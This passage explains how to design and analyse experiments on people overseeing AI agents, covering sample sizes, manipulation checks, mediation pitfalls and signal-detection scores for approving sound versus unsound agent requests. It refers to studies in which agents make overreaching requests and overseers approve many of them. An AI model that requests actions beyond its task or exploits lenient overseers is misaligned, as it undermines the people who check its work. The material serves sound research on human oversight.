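The first coaching experiment in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* had ten people in each combination of coach and location. In groups that small, the difference between 60 and 50 per cent is one person, and a study would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, the true rates would have to be more than 50 points apart, for example 77 and 23 per cent.

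That comparison slightly understates what the coaching experiment could detect, because it measured practice in seconds, which gives more information per person than a yes or no. Even so, two groups of ten can reliably reveal only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The woman's advantage over the robots was about 1.4, with 20 people per coach, so the experiment could detect it easily, but most effects of presence are probably much smaller.

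A factorial experiment uses people efficiently because everyone contributes to the estimate of every main effect. At the invented rates, detecting the 25-point effect of authority would take about 30 people in each of the four groups, and detecting the ten-point effect of presence would take about 180 per group. Detecting the ten-point interaction would take about 730 per group, or about 2,900 in all, because it is a difference between two differences, each with its own sampling error.

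Varying source attribution would double the number of groups without doubling the total number of people needed to detect these effects, since the researchers could average over it. But testing whether the interaction itself differs by ten points between the agent's steps and the colleague's would take more than 11,000 people, so it would be sensible to leave that question out.

Giving each overseer many requests reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of requests, because one person's answers resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, 20 answers carry as much information as about three independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3)). The comparison of 60 with 50 per cent would then need about 130 people per group instead of 390. Much longer sessions would add little information and might tire people.

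### Checking what the manipulations changed

A voice might make an agent seem senior or clever as well as present, so researchers need separate questionnaire items for presence and entitlement, such as "I felt that someone was there and noticed what I did" and "The agent was entitled to expect my approval". They should also ask participants how competent the agent seemed and have them say in their own words whose request it was. Ideally, the voice would change only the answers about presence, and the manager's backing would change only the answers about entitlement. If the voice changed both, researchers could not attribute its effect on approval to presence alone.

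Chang and colleagues did not ask about presence and authority separately, but they did use five questions to test whether people had noticed the differences in the robot's behaviour. The averages were 5.03 for the chatty version and 4.87 for the clipped one on a seven-point scale. With 942 people, such a difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two robots cannot have seemed very different to most viewers. People also rated the two versions as about equally capable (5.51 and 5.46), which makes it less likely that they complied with the chatty robot because it seemed more competent.

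Asking people about authority before they decide whether to comply may make them think about authority, while asking afterwards lets their decisions influence their answers. One solution is to ask a separate group that sees the same requests but makes no decisions.

### Why a measured feeling does not prove a cause

Researchers often also test whether a feeling explains a manipulation's effect. For example, Juenke, Petri and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* that social presence and legitimacy mediate compliance with AI leaders. A mediation analysis estimates a mediator's contribution by multiplying the manipulation's effect on the mediator by the mediator's association with the outcome. Suppose the speaking agent increases rated presence by one point, and each point of presence is associated with six percentage points more approval. The analysis then attributes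 six of the voice's ten percentage points to presence.

Only the first of these numbers comes from random assignment, because the researchers decide who hears a voice but not who feels that someone is there. Agreeable people might both report more presence and approve more requests, which would produce the six points even if presence had no effect. Approving requests could also make people feel closer to the agent afterwards. Measuring presence before people decide helps with the second problem but not the first.

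In the pay-cut experiments, for example, perceived mind looked like a mediator until the researchers varied it in an AI and found no effect.

A better test would directly reduce people's sense of being noticed. If a voice works by creating that sense, it should have less effect on participants who are told that the agent keeps no record of refusals and cannot react to them. The check questions would then show whether this message made the agent seem less present, as intended, or just less competent.

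### Sound and unsound requests

Every group should see the same mixture of sound and unsound requests, because approving a request is a mistake only if the request is unsound. If every request were unsound, researchers could not tell an overseer who approves everything from one who tries to judge and often fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates people's sensitivity (how well they tell bad cases from good ones) from their criterion (how much evidence of a problem they need before they refuse).

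Let H be the share of unsound requests that people refuse and F the share of sound ones that they refuse. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, sensitivity is d′ and the criterion is c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell the two kinds apart. A positive c means they lean towards approving.

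Suppose that overseers refuse 40 per cent of unsound requests and 5 per cent of sound ones. Then d′ = −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39 and c = −½ × (−0.25 − 1.64) = 0.95. The table compares these overseers with two other invented groups.

| Overseers | Approve sound | Approve unsound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Same sensitivity, neutral criterion | 76% | 24% | 1.39 | 0 |
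| Same criterion, lower sensitivity | 88% | 76% | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The original group can tell sound requests from unsound ones reasonably well. With the same sensitivity and no bias towards approval, they would approve only 24 per cent of the unsound requests, although they would also refuse many more of the sound ones. Their main problem is that they are too willing to approve requests in general. The last group's problem is instead that it distinguishes poorly between sound and unsound requests, so making it stricter would mostly block useful work.

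Yan's data allow the same calculation for real people. Participants who decided on every action approved 94.1 per cent of the required actions and 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. Leaving out the phone call to the airport raises d′ to about 2.0, so the estimate depends partly on which requests researchers classify as unsound.

For the people in Yan's study whose requests first went through an AI reviewer, d′ was only about 1.3, while c was similar. The reviewer had already cleared eight of the 11 required actions, so the only sound requests these people saw were the three it had flagged as doubtful. Their low d′ therefore does not show that the reviewer made them less discerning.

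When scores are calculated for individuals, an overseer who refuses none of ten sound requests has an F of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, so F becomes 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.05.

Asking overseers how well they are doing cannot replace testing them with unsound requests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents, and their confidence stayed about the same across tasks though their success at finding defects varied substantially. Yan's participants likewise reported having a lot of control under all three permission systems, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

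The two measures would also show how a voice or a manager's backing affects people's decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, uses them to separate two effects that a long and rigorous-looking explanation could have. It could lower sensitivity by making errors harder to catch, or it could raise doubt and make the overseer quicker to refuse both good and bad work. A speaking agent that distracted people would lower their sensitivity. If it made refusing awkward, people would approve more good and bad work alike, and c would rise.

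Growing trust would also raise c, so a higher c does not prove deference. Researchers would still have to ask participants whether they thought each action was a good idea.

A lenient criterion is sometimes appropriate. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one request in 100 is unsound, the original group's criterion is about right when approving an unsound request does 26 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. If half of the requests are unsound, as in many experiments, the same criterion makes sense only when refusing a sound request does almost four times as much harm as approving an unsound one. Participants who bring their working habits into the laboratory may therefore look careless, so researchers should tell them roughly how many requests are unsound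 and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.
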